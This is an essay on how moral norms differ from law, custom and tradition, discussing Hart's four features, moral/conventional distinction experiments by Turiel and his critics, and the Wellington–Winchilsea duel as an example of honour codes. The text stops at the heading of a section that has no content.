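# Shame, duty and remorse: how moral norms regulate conduct, compared with law, custom and tradition

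## How moral norms differ from laws, customs and traditions

Moral norms are standards of conduct that people regard as important in themselves and as binding whatever any authority says. They often overlap with the other main regulators of conduct, which are law, custom and tradition. Nearly every society, for example, has both a law and a moral norm against theft. Philosophers and jurists have long tried to say what sets moral norms apart. According to one old answer, people hold one another to moral norms only because they regard one another as free to choose, and these norms are enforced mainly by people's own shame, sense of duty and remorse, whereas law relies on courts, fines and prisons.

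A broken promise illustrates how moral norms differ from law, custom and tradition. A woman in a farming village promises to help her neighbour bring in his hay on Saturday. The weather that day is fine, but she goes to the lake instead.

A court would probably not enforce her promise. English law generally enforces a promise only if the person made it in a formal deed or received something in return for it, and a favour between neighbours meets neither condition. If the man had hired her and her baler for the day, he would have had a contract, and he could have chosen whether to sue her for what her absence cost him.

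Now suppose that the families of this village regularly help with one another's haymaking. People will remark on her absence, and some will be slow to help her next year. They would do so even if she had promised nothing, because she departed from the practice. If the village has also cut this particular meadow together on the last Saturday of June for longer than anyone can remember, people will tell her that her mother and grandmother always came.

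To make a moral complaint, the neighbour need only tell her, "You promised." He doesn't have to appeal to a court, to what other families do or to what earlier generations did. His complaint would be valid even if nobody else in the village knew of the promise, but not if she could not keep her promise because she spent Saturday in hospital.

### The regulators and the feelings

Law consists of rules that officials identify, change and apply, and that they typically back with threatened penalties. The officials matter more than the penalties, as the British philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) illustrated in the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a small community that has shared rules against violence, theft and deceit but no legislature or courts. Its members have no way to settle disagreements about what the rules are. The rules can change only gradually,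 as new ones take hold and old ones fade. Disputes over whether somebody has broken a rule may continue indefinitely because nobody has the authority to decide. The community can remedy each defect by adding a rule about its other rules. A rule of recognition determines which rules count, a rule of change empowers somebody to make and repeal them, and a rule of adjudication empowers somebody to decide whether a rule has been broken. Hart held that a community has a legal system once it has all of these.

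A custom is a regular practice of a group, and people who depart from it draw comment or disapproval. It may be recent, like bringing cake to the office on one's birthday. A tradition is a practice that people keep up because earlier generations handed it down, so it cannot be new. Many practices are both. The village haymaking is a custom in that neighbours expect it of each other, and a tradition in that they do it because their grandparents did. Either may also become law if the officials of a legal system treat long practice as one of the criteria for a legal rule.

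A legal right is an entitlement under law that its holder may claim against others, and often waive. Hart explained it using the image implicit in the word "obligation", of a bond or chain on the person who owes something. In criminal law the community or its officials hold the other end, while in civil law a private individual holds it and may choose whether to enforce the obligation. The man who had hired the baler would have a right of this second kind.

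When writers compare "rights" with morality as regulators of conduct, they mean rights under law. German *Recht*, French *droit* and Italian *diritto* encourage this usage, because each word means both the body of law and a person's entitlement under it. A translated sentence about "rights and morals" may therefore be about law and morals. But some rights are moral rather than legal. Hart (1961), in *Justice and Morality*, the eighth chapter of the same book, pointed out that people use the vocabulary of rights, obligations and duties for morality too, and that outside the law they share a conviction that each has a right not to be harmed by the others in certain ways. The neighbour has a moral right to the woman's help with his hay, although no court would enforce it, and he can release her from her promise.

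Duty means what a norm binds a person to do, and also the motive of doing it for that reason. Philosophers as different as Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill gave this motive a large place. Neither sense is the same as feeling under pressure. Hart contrasted a man who hands his money to a gunman with a man who owes rent. The gunman's victim was obliged to pay, in the sense that he paid to avoid something worse, but he had no obligation to. A hardened swindler who slips away without paying his rent had an obligation, even though he felt nothing. Shame and remorse may keep most people to their duties, but any theory that gives these feelings a central role has to allow that people who lack them still have duties.

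Shame, guilt and remorse, which Hart mentions together as one kind of pressure, are different feelings. Shame is the painful sense of being diminished in the eyes of others, real or imagined. The woman feels it when she meets the hay wagon on her way home with a towel over her shoulder, and she may feel it just thinking about meeting it. Guilt is the painful sense of having done something wrong. It requires no onlooker, so she can feel it in the middle of the lake. Remorse is guilt about what one has done to someone, with the wish to undo or repair it. If she feels remorse, she thinks of the man working alone until dark, and on Sunday she offers to help him with what remains.

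Shame, guilt and remorse do not always occur together. People feel shame over a stammer or a shabby coat, though they have done nothing wrong, so shame can support a dress code as readily as a moral norm. A believer who secretly breaks a fast may feel guilt but no remorse, having injured nobody. All three feelings act as internal sanctions. A sanction is any unpleasant consequence that supports a norm, whether other people impose it or the offender feels it. An internal sanction is a painful feeling about one's own breach, which can occur even if nobody else knows. Conscience is a person's judgement of their own conduct, together with the feelings that enforce that judgement.

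### Hart's four features

Hart began with what legal and moral obligations have in common. Both bind people whether or not they consent, and serious social pressure supports both. People take compliance for granted and seldom praise it. The obligations mostly concern situations that recur throughout life, and any normal adult can meet them.

Hart distinguished morality from law by four features: importance, immunity from deliberate change, the voluntary character of moral offences, and the form of moral pressure. He proposed these as a more exact replacement for the best-known distinction, which jurists inherited from Kant, that law requires only outward behaviour while morality requires only a good will. Hart thought the Kantian distinction badly misleading because it implies that legal and moral rules can never have the same content, when both can forbid killing. But he also thought the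 contrast between outer and inner had recurred too often to be baseless.

Hart listed importance as a feature of moral norms because a legal rule can lack it. Everyone may agree that a statute is pointless and should be repealed, but it remains law until the legislature repeals it. A moral norm that nobody any longer thought worth maintaining would have ceased to be part of that society's morality. Hart gave several signs of importance. People follow moral norms against strong passions and even when they must sacrifice their own interests. They press others to conform, and they teach the norms to everyone as a matter of course. They also believe that life would change greatly for the worse if the norms lapsed. Rules of dress and manners may be tiresome, but following them requires no great sacrifice, and little else would change if people dropped them. Hart added that some customs kept up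 for old times' sake may once have been moral norms and lost that status as people stopped caring about them.

Importance here means the importance people attach to a norm, which may be misplaced. Hart knew that some ugly norms would therefore count as moral. His examples include a society in which a widow has a duty to throw herself on her husband's funeral pyre, and the condemnation of homosexuality in his own country, which people insisted on strongly but did not base on any calculation of harm. He called these norms part of a society's morality because they work in people's lives just as defensible norms do. Calling them moral in this sense does not imply approval. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, sets out Hart's distinction between positive morality, which a group actually accepts and shares, and critical morality, the general principles by which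 people judge social institutions, including positive morality. Hart relied on this distinction in his later quarrel with the judge Patrick Devlin over whether criminal law should enforce sexual morality. He also expected every positive morality to contain a common core, which, as Cuypers notes, includes keeping promises, honesty, fair dealing, respect for property and limits on violence.

Moral norms, unlike laws, are immune from deliberate change. A government can declare that an act will be a crime from 1 January, but if it declared that the act would be immoral from that date, listeners would suspect a joke or a confusion. Traditions share this immunity, and Hart's best-known illustration of it is a story, perhaps apocryphal, about the headmaster of a new English school who announced that, from the beginning of the next term, it would be a tradition for senior boys to wear a certain dress.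 The headmaster could make this a rule, but only years of practice could make it a tradition.

Hart accepted that moral norms change and that laws are sometimes among the causes. A ban on Guy Fawkes bonfires might end the tradition. Compulsory military service may become a tradition that outlasts the statute, and laws requiring honesty or humane treatment may eventually raise what people expect of one another. Often, though, the old norm survives alongside a statute that forbids what it requires. Leslie Green, a philosopher of law at Oxford, argues in *Should Law Improve Morality?* that law can improve a society's morality and often should be used to try. His example, given in the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Law and Morality* (2013), is what people regard as valid consent to sex. This is consistent with Hart's claim, because a validly passed statute on consent certainly changes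 the law, but whether it changes people's moral views always depends on how they respond. Constitutional entrenchment does not make a law like a moral norm either. It may prevent the ordinary legislature from changing the law, but an amendment can restore that power, whereas the idea of a parliament for morals makes no sense in any country.

Hart called moral offences voluntary, meaning that "I could not help it" is always an excuse in morals. Someone who breaks a moral norm unintentionally, after taking every possible precaution, escapes blame, and anyone who went on blaming them would be doing wrong. Criminal law follows this principle up to a point, since it generally requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) for serious crimes. But because states of mind are hard to prove, a court may ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen or controlled and ignore the defendant's own limits. Some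 systems excuse ignorance but not weakness of will. Both criminal and civil law also impose strict liability in some cases, holding people responsible for an outcome without proof of intention or carelessness. Its defenders argue that somebody should compensate accident victims, and that those whose activities cause the accidents tend to have the money to pay and the chance to insure. A strict-liability law may be criticised as harsh but is still a law, whereas Hart wrote that strict liability in morals comes close to a contradiction in terms.

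If the woman had come to bale the hay as a friend and her baler had broken down despite good maintenance, the neighbour would have no grounds to blame her. But if he had hired her, she would usually still have to pay for his loss under English contract law.

Hart limited this feature in two ways. The excuse is only for people who took every precaution open to them. A woman who drinks so much on Friday night that she cannot stand on Saturday morning has no such excuse, because she could have avoided it on Friday. He also distinguished an excuse from a justification. A man who kills in necessary self-defence is justified because the rules permit what he did, whereas a man who kills by pure accident is only excused, and his act is still one to deplore. Morality therefore does cover outward conduct, but a person must have had a certain control over that conduct before anyone may blame them.

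The form of moral pressure is the feature closest to the old idea that morality is enforced from within. To stop a friend from doing wrong, people remind him of what he is about to do, with words such as "That would be a lie" or "That would be to break your promise." The reminder works only if he already respects the norm, and the speaker presumes that he does. The speaker also expects the words to make him feel shame or guilt, which Hart called the internal analogue of the fear of punishment. Legal pressure, by contrast, typically consists of threats of punishment or other unpleasant consequences. By Hart's test, if people used only threats to dissuade one another from breaking a rule, that rule could not be part of their morality, though it could still be part of their law.

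He qualified the point with "characteristically, though not exclusively". Moral offenders also face contempt, broken friendships and ostracism, and sometimes threats. In his fifth chapter he went further and allowed that appeals to conscience and physical sanctions may both support the same rule, with neither clearly predominant. In that case, there may be no answer to whether the rule belongs to morality or to rudimentary law.

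### The comparison in a table

Hart said less about custom than about law and morality, and he did not discuss excuses for lapses from tradition, so the table's entries on these points extend what he wrote.

| | Law | Custom | Tradition | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone enact or repeal it? | Yes, officials can | No; it grows and fades with practice | No; it needs time and repetition | No, though new laws may lead people to change their views |
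| Is "I could not help it" always an excuse? | No; some liability is strict | No; a custom too may hold people strictly to account | Not always; people may mind the lapse whatever its cause | Yes, according to Hart |
| What pressure typically supports it? | Threats of official penalties | Comment, reminders, disapproval | Appeals to what earlier generations did | Appeals to respect for the norm, with shame, guilt and remorse behind them |
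| Must people think it important? | No | No | No; it may survive for old times' sake | Yes |

The table describes kinds of norm, and an individual law or custom may have more of the moral features than the table lists for its kind. For example, people think the law against murder is supremely important, courts require a guilty mind, and most citizens obey it out of conscience, without thinking of prison. It lacks only immunity from deliberate change, since a legislature could amend it. A school tradition has that immunity but may have none of the other features. This is why Hart presented his features as distinguishing morality "collectively". To find out whether a rule belongs to a society's morality, one has to check for all of them.

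### Cane's objection

Peter Cane, a legal scholar at the Australian National University, argues in *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action* (2012) that none of the four features clearly distinguishes morality from law. He proposes instead that morality differs from law in its role in reasoning about what to do, because it is the source of the ultimate standards by which people assess conduct. People can always ask whether a valid law is morally acceptable, and the answer may count against obeying it.

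On Hart's account, a moral norm must have all four features, while a particular law may well have three of them. The only one he denied to law is immunity from deliberate change, since legislatures can make and repeal laws. Reasons to doubt the four features are easy to find, some of them in Hart's own work. Many laws are as important as any moral norm, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. This overlap does little damage to his account. A moral norm that lacked one of the features would be a more serious problem for it, and at least two possible examples deserve a look.

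One is strict liability. The philosophical essay *Strict moral liability* (2019) starts from strict liability in tort law, the law of civil injuries, and argues that morality contains it too. If that is right, people can be morally answerable for harm they could not have avoided. Hart plainly thought otherwise, since he wrote that the law sometimes enforces compensation where morally it might not be due. But liability in tort is mainly liability to pay for a loss, while his principle about excuses concerns blame. Someone could owe the victim of an accident some repair without deserving blame for it. In that case Hart's claim still holds for moral blame, but not for moral responsibility in general.

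Promises are another kind of apparent counterexample, but they do not refute Hart's claim about enactment, because that claim concerns general norms. By saying a few words on Thursday, the woman deliberately gave herself a moral obligation for Saturday, and her neighbour could have cancelled it. Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, uses promises to show that a plain social fact can have moral consequences, because whether someone has made a promise is a matter of fact, yet promises bind morally. Hart had already compared making a contract to a small act of legislation by private people, and he found an elementary version of the same power underlying the moral practice of promising. But the woman created only one obligation, owed to one man. She did not create the general norm that people should keep their promises, and neither she nor anyone else can repeal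 it.

The contrast between threats and appeals to respect is harder to defend, because law may not rely on threats alone. Green argues that every legal system makes moral claims on the people it governs. Judges speak as if their orders themselves gave people a reason to comply, beyond avoiding a further penalty for contempt. In his view, a regime that only ordered people about would not be a legal system. Neither would one that only put prices on conduct, since it could not distinguish a penalty from a tax. Green adds that law's moral claims may be unsound or even cynical, and that Hart himself denied that law necessarily makes them. If Green is right, appeals to duty are as much a part of law as of morality.

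Hart's test can accommodate much of this. Hart himself rejected the picture of law as a gunman's orders on a grand scale, and he called threats only the typical form of legal pressure. The test also requires an appeal to conscience only for moral norms. If a parking regulation were backed by nothing but a fine, it would still be a legal rule, even if Green is right that a whole legal system could not consist of such rules. But if people avoided lying purely to escape a penalty, the norm against lying would no longer be a moral norm for them. This difference remains, though it is narrower than the slogan that law works from without and morality from within.

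Cane's alternative also has a weakness. Ultimate standards fit critical morality well, because people use it to judge everything else, but they fit positive morality less well. The norms that a village or a nation happens to share are themselves open to moral criticism, as Hart's case of the widow and the pyre shows, so they can hardly be ultimate. Calling a standard ultimate also describes its place in an argument without explaining what moves a person to spend a Saturday bringing in somebody else's hay. Hart's list is better for explaining that, while Cane's proposal addresses what should prevail when a law and a moral reason conflict.

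Hart's own weak spot, I would say on the evidence of his text, lies elsewhere than in the boundary with law.

Moral norms differ quite sharply from laws in that nobody can enact them. They differ less sharply from customs, which nobody can enact either and which also rest on other people's disapproval. The remaining difference is mostly one of degree, in how much people care and how guilty they feel about a breach when nobody is watching. A custom would count as part of a group's morality by Hart's criteria if the group cared about it enough and enforced it by conscience. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether ordinary people draw a firmer line than that between moral norms and mere conventions.

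## An experiment on whether people separate morality from convention

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel began these experiments with small children in the 1970s. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg believed that children up to about the age of six understand wrongness as little more than liability to punishment. If so, young children have only one kind of norm, and it resembles the picture of law that Hart rejected, as nothing more than orders backed by threats. Turiel suspected that children separate morality from convention much earlier. He needed a way to test this without asking four-year-olds to define either word.

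In this research, "convention" includes customs, such as what people wear to school, and rules a teacher sets, such as raising one's hand before speaking.

### Turiel's task

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a task in which an interviewer tells a child about someone breaking a rule, such as a child who pushes another off a swing or one who comes to school in pyjamas. The interviewer asks whether this was wrong and, in many versions, how bad it was. The interviewer then asks about authority (would it be all right if the teacher said that this school had no rule against it?) and scope (would it also be wrong for a child at a school in another town or country?). Finally, the child explains why it was wrong.

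Turiel took the questions about authority and scope from philosophers who had tried to define morality. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgements apply to everyone in similar circumstances. Alan Gewirth had argued that moral requirements apply to people regardless of their own wishes or the practices of an institution.

*Social Domain Theory*, an online overview of this research, quotes part of an interview with a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy at her preschool hit another child too hard. She knew of a rule against hitting hard. When the interviewer asked whether hitting hard would be all right if there were no rule, she said no, because the other child could get hurt and start to cry.

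Most children answer as she did. They say that hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and wrong in other places too, because it harms the victim. They also disapprove of chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name, but they think that the teacher could allow these things and that other schools may have different rules. When explaining why these things are wrong, they mention what people expect, what the teacher said, or the risk of punishment. Most children show this pattern by their fourth birthday, and many do earlier. Researchers have also found it in adults, in autistic children and in people of many nationalities and religions. Kohlberg was wrong about young children, at least when the broken rules are as simple as these.

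It is less clear how far the result supports Hart. The question about authority closely matches one of his four features of moral norms, their immunity from deliberate change. But Hart thought that nobody could repeal a custom by decree either. If a teacher can make it acceptable to chew gum in class, then the ban on gum was an enacted rule, not a custom in Hart's sense. Turiel's question about authority therefore separates morality from enacted rules better than it separates morality from custom. The question about other places is a better test of the difference between morality and custom, because people readily accept that customs differ between towns.

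The breaches in the two groups also differ in seriousness. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional breaches that children considered equally serious. According to the philosopher David Shoemaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the children then failed to distinguish the two kinds and tended to treat the conventional rules as more obligatory. A conference paper is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if a moral norm were simply a custom that people care about a great deal.

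### Harm that an authority permits

In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues pointed out that nearly all the examples of harm in this research came from the schoolyard, even when psychologists were questioning imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues suspected that adults would answer differently about flogging, slavery or the abuse of prisoners.

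The researchers put a "Four Minute Morality Survey" online and analysed the answers of 1,635 adults, 16% of whom lived outside the United States. They wrote nine pairs of scenarios, and each participant saw one pair, chosen at random, in one of two orders. After each scenario, the participant said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

Six of the pairs kept the harm constant and varied whether an authority had forbidden it. In one pair, a teacher, Ms Williams, spanks a disruptive boy who repeatedly hits other children. In one version, both the law and her principal forbid spanking. In the other, the law allows it and the principal has told her she may do it. In another pair, Sergeant Anderson threatens and physically abuses elite American commandos during mock interrogations, which often leave injuries lasting a week or more. In one version he acts against the Pentagon's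 orders, and in the other he has his superiors' approval.

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when no authority had forbidden it | Said it was OK when an authority had forbidden it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Since each participant judged both versions, at least 49% of those who read about Sergeant Anderson must have found his conduct acceptable without the ban and unacceptable with it. Among those who read about Ms Williams, the minimum is 39%. Turiel's account predicts that very few people would answer this way about harm.

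Two of the remaining pairs tested whether people condemn a harm in every time and place. Many more participants accepted an officer giving a drunken sailor five lashes when the scenario was set 300 years ago than when it was set in 2004. The setting made much less difference for slavery, which 11% accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. The researchers mention in a footnote that, for most of their scenarios, people's answers depended on which version they read first. This order effect, which the researchers did not know how to interpret, is a reason for caution about a gap as small as the one over slavery.

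Defenders of Turiel's distinction object to the choice of scenarios. Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that these scenarios mix a moral rule with a rule about obeying authority, and that for some people the rule about authority overrides the moral one. He adds that the whipping, spanking and prisoner scenarios are not typical cases of someone plainly harming or wronging a victim. Whipping and spanking, for instance, are punishments. A participant may believe that a boy who keeps hitting others deserves a smack, and also that a teacher should not defy her principal. She will accept the spanking when the principal allows it and reject it when he forbids it. But she never thought the smack itself was morally wrong, so her answers don't show that she thinks an authority can make a moral wrong acceptable.

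This is a good reply about spanking and whipping, and it extends fairly easily to the commandos, whose ordeal is meant to prepare them for capture. It works less well for hitting, because a rule about obedience can explain why only 14% accepted hitting when an authority had forbidden it, but not why 52% accepted it otherwise. Unless those participants saw some excuse for the blow, they were not answering as Turiel's four-year-olds do. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) published a further critique, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly responded in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the question as open. I think the survey leaves the contrast between hitting and pyjamas intact, but makes it hard to believe that people treat everything they call harmful as a clearly moral matter.

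### Other societies

Before Kelly and colleagues asked whether some harms fall outside morality, anthropologists and cultural psychologists had asked whether morality includes acts that harm nobody. Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, and Americans in a middle-class part of Chicago. Both groups thought kicking a sleeping dog was morally wrong. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both serious moral wrongs.

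Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed these acts to be harmful. They thought that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also thought that fish was a "hot" food that might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit. On this reading, both groups thought harm was wrong but disagreed about what causes it.

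Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (1993) therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. In one of their stories, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People of lower social and economic status in the study were more likely to treat such acts as moral wrongs, both in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, and status mattered much more than the city. But one of the two test questions was whether somebody should stop or punish the offender, and Turiel's school rejects this test because people also punish breaches of convention. Haidt's team did not ask whether an authority could permit the act.

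Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues (2016, 2020), working in Mongolia and with Chinese participants, avoided both problems by asking whether anyone was harmed and keeping close to Turiel's own questions about authority and place. Their participants said that many acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple, harmed nobody, yet often judged them by the moral pattern. This is better evidence than Haidt's that morality extends beyond harm, though it comes from only two studies. Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2015) found another kind of variation in seven societies, where people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away.

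So people in many places distinguish between norms that an authority can suspend and norms that it cannot. They disagree about which norms belong in the second group, and their answers do not seem to depend on harm alone.

### Spitting at the table

If harm does not explain why people separate morality from convention, emotion might. In *Norms with Feeling*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) proposed that the distinction depends on both knowledge of which actions are forbidden, learned mostly from parents and others around them, and an emotional response to some of those actions. On his account, people treat rules against causing suffering as more than convention because seeing or imagining suffering upsets them. Nichols predicted that people would also treat a rule that has nothing to do with suffering as more than convention if breaking it arouses strong feeling for some other reason.

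Nichols used stories about disgusting behaviour. In one, a man named Bill spits in his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. Participants said whether this was all right, and whether it would be all right if the hosts had announced beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Nichols compared the answers with those about ordinary moral breaches, such as hitting, and ordinary conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school.

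The answers about Bill resembled those about hitting. Most participants thought the hosts could not make the spitting acceptable, but their explanations mentioned disgust, not harm. Children also said it would be wrong elsewhere, whereas college students did not. In a second experiment, Nichols measured how easily people felt disgust. Those who felt it easily judged the disgusting breaches more serious and were less likely to think the hosts could permit them.

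Bill has broken a rule of table manners, a clear case of convention. The main difference between him and a guest who uses the wrong fork is that he makes people feel sick. If that is enough to make people think his act is wrong even when the hosts allow it, then their sense that a norm binds whatever anyone says may come partly from how they feel when someone breaks it.

Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron (2009) repeated the dinner party experiment and also asked whether Bill's behaviour had negatively affected anyone, which Nichols had not asked. The 71% of participants who thought it had affected the other guests were more likely to say that the hosts' permission would not make it acceptable. The researchers also measured how easily participants felt disgust two weeks before telling them the story, so that the story could not influence their answers about themselves. This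 measure no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong without a rule against it. Royzman (2011) adds that perceived harm also best predicted how people judged incest between siblings.

Kelly and colleagues tested Nichols's theory with the last of their nine pairs, about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals. They assumed that this would arouse strong feeling, and found that 74% of participants accepted the practice when it took place in a foreign culture, but only 56% when it took place in Northern California. This result alone is only weak evidence against the theory, because Nichols's own college students had not extended their condemnation of spitting to other places, and Kelly and colleagues did not measure how their participants felt.

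Royzman's first finding is more damaging, but it leaves a possible role for feeling. Bill's fellow guests suffer mainly by being disgusted, so anyone who counts that as harm is still basing the judgment partly on disgust, though the guests' rather than their own. The two-week gap is better evidence against Nichols, because it bears directly on his claim that the judgment depends on the disgust of the person making it.

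### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopaths can typically reason normally and say what the rules are, but they show no guilt or remorse for what they do. If people need such feelings to separate morality from convention, psychopaths should fail Turiel's task.

The psychologist James Blair (1995) gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic prisoners and ten other prisoners, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The psychopaths did not distinguish between moral and conventional breaches, while the other prisoners answered much as ordinary adults do. The philosopher Neil Levy concluded that, to a psychopath, hurting somebody is no more wrong than double-parking, and that psychopaths should therefore not bear moral responsibility for their crimes.

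*Psychopaths and blame* notes that Blair's prisoners tended to say that no breach was acceptable, even if an authority allowed it. This does not fit Levy's conclusion, which suggests that they would mistake moral rules for conventions. If they had thought of hitting as a breach of convention, they should have said that a teacher could permit it. Instead, they said that a teacher could not permit even talking in class. They may have lacked the empathy to see what was special about the harmful acts, and so treated all the rules alike. Another possible explanation is that prisoners have an obvious reason to condemn everything a researcher mentions.

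In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced-choice format to reduce the temptation to answer strategically. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he separated moral from conventional breaches, though intelligence and some narrower traits within psychopathy helped to explain performance. In a 2013 review that also covered five other kinds of test, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement seem to be subtle.

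The two studies have opposite implications for the old view that morality works from within. If Blair was right, people without guilt or empathy cannot properly tell which norms are moral, so these feelings help make moral judgement possible. If Aharoni and colleagues are right, a man can recognise that hurting others would be wrong whatever the rules said, and still feel nothing when he does it. Guilt would then matter much more for keeping moral norms than for identifying them. I give the second study more weight because it was larger and dealt with a serious weakness of the first. It also fits Hart's example of the swindler, who has an obligation to pay his rent whether or not he feels guilty about not paying.

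The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that to judge an act morally wrong is to judge that it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent it. Nichols objected that children pass Turiel's task by the age of four but do not understand guilt until about seven. This is a problem for Gibbard if children who pass the task are making moral judgements. Feelings could still matter to those judgements, since a child can be upset at having hurt a friend years before she understands guilt.

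### Foot on etiquette and Southwood on social practices

The philosopher Philippa Foot questioned how much it means to say that a norm binds people regardless of what they want. Kant had contrasted hypothetical imperatives, which tell people how to get something they want, with the categorical imperatives of morality, which apply regardless of what they want. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot observed that rules of etiquette also apply regardless of what people want. For example, etiquette requires guests to answer a third-person invitation in the third person. A guest who doesn't care about etiquette can ignore this rule, but it still applies to him.

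Few people would say that a man has a reason to follow a rule of etiquette if he cares about nothing that following it would achieve. Foot asked why morality should be different. A man who rejects morality may be a villain, but it takes a further argument to show that he is irrational. She suggested that moral demands might seem especially inescapable merely because people were taught them so strictly. Foot later gave up her view about reasons for acting, but her point about etiquette does not depend on it.

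Turiel's task avoids part of this difficulty because the interviewer asks about the teacher's permission, not the offender's wishes. A rule of etiquette applies to a guest who doesn't care about it, but hosts can usually suspend it. Passing the task doesn't answer Foot's question about reasons, because a person may sincerely believe that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it and still ask why that should matter to him.

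In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Nicholas Southwood distinguishes moral from conventional judgements by their grounds. People base a conventional judgement at least partly on a social practice they believe exists, but they do not base a moral judgement on such a practice. In the village haymaking, the complaint "Families here help one another with the hay" fails if they don't, whereas "You promised" does not depend on whether other villagers keep their promises.

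The proposal has to allow for judgements that take account of a practice without ultimately resting on it. Driving on the right in Britain is wrong because it could kill people, although the danger arises only because others drive on the left. With that allowance, the proposal explains why the same act can be a moral breach to one person and a conventional one to another. Someone in Bhubaneswar who thinks it wrong for the widow to eat fish because it will make her suffer is making a moral judgement, even if it rests on a false belief, while someone who objects only because widows there don't eat fish is making a conventional one. To tell these judgements apart, an interviewer would have to rely on the last question in Turiel's task, about why the act is wrong.

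People's explanations do not always match their other answers. In 1991 Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb asked American students about incest. Many said that it was wrong in other countries too, whatever the law or common practice there. But they explained this by appealing to what is normal or natural, to religion, or to custom and tradition, and seldom mentioned harm, justice or rights. These students' judgement counts as moral by the questions about authority and place. For those who appealed to custom, however, it counts as conventional by Southwood's criterion, unless they had reasons that they could not put into words.

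## Duelling and foot-binding: shame in the service of custom and tradition

Some customs govern conduct as strongly as any moral norm, even when the law forbids them and moralists condemn them. British gentlemen fought duels for about three centuries, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for much longer. People who failed to conform faced shame, but both practices died out quickly in the end. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah uses both as main examples in *The Honor Code* (2010), his book about how such practices end.

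### Wellington and Winchilsea

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, was steering a bill through Parliament to let Catholics sit there. The Earl of Winchilsea, who belonged to the wing of Wellington's party that opposed the bill, wrote to a London newspaper that Wellington's earlier support for the founding of King's College, an Anglican institution, had been a "blind" to hide his plans from Protestants. Dolphin's *Gentlemanly Satisfaction* reconstructs what followed, largely from the papers of Sir Henry Hardinge, Wellington's second (the friend who acts for a duellist). Dolphin explains that a gentleman could safely attack another's opinions and even his intelligence, but attacking his character risked a challenge to a duel.

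Wellington asked for an apology. Winchilsea offered to express regret if Wellington would state that he had not been planning the bill when he supported the college. Wellington refused to justify himself to a man who had insulted him. On the evening of 20 March he demanded the satisfaction that "a Gentleman never refuses to give", and the next morning they met at Battersea Fields, south of the Thames.

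VPM's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010), an extract from Appiah's book, describes the duel between Wellington and Winchilsea. The men stood twelve paces apart. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea then fired into the air. Winchilsea's second, Lord Falmouth, announced that his friend, "having received the Duke's fire", now felt free to make amends, and took a written apology out of his pocket. Winchilsea had therefore been ready to admit his mistake before anybody fired, but he could not honourably do so until he had shown that he was not apologising out of fear. Falmouth had told Hardinge on the field that he thought the newspaper letter indefensible, but he still loaded the pistol.

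Killing a man in a duel was murder under English law. If Wellington had killed Winchilsea, he would have faced trial in the House of Lords and would at least have had to resign, according to a review of *The Honor Code* in The New York Review of Books. The churches objected too. *The Life of Honor* (Appiah, 2012), a lecture based on the book, cites the Council of Trent, which condemned duelling in 1563, and the evangelical politician William Wilberforce, who wrote in 1797 that duellists put the favour of man before the approval of God. Enlightenment critics added that duelling was irrational because the result did not depend on which man was in the wrong.

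Gentlemen fought anyway because they had a sense of honour. Appiah told Big Think that this means caring about whether one is entitled to respect under a code. Wellington, however, later wrote to the Duke of Buckingham that his duel with Winchilsea had been part of the campaign for the Catholic bill. He had seen at once that Winchilsea's letter gave him an advantage, and he claimed that after the duel men were ashamed to repeat the slanders against him. Wellington may therefore have felt little shame himself, but his plan could work only because the people watching believed in the code.

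The code had some of the marks of a moral norm. Gentlemen thought it important enough to die for, and no authority could repeal it. James I issued an ordinance against duelling, but he could not make it honourable to refuse a challenge. The duty to fight would look moral by Turiel's question about authority, but it would look more like a custom by his question about scope, because gentlemen did not expect a butcher to answer an insult with pistols, and they were supposed to ignore a challenge from anyone below their class. Soon after the duel, Wellington took a newspaper editor to court for libel. He could hardly have challenged the editor, since few people regarded political journalists as gentlemen.

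### How duelling became ridiculous

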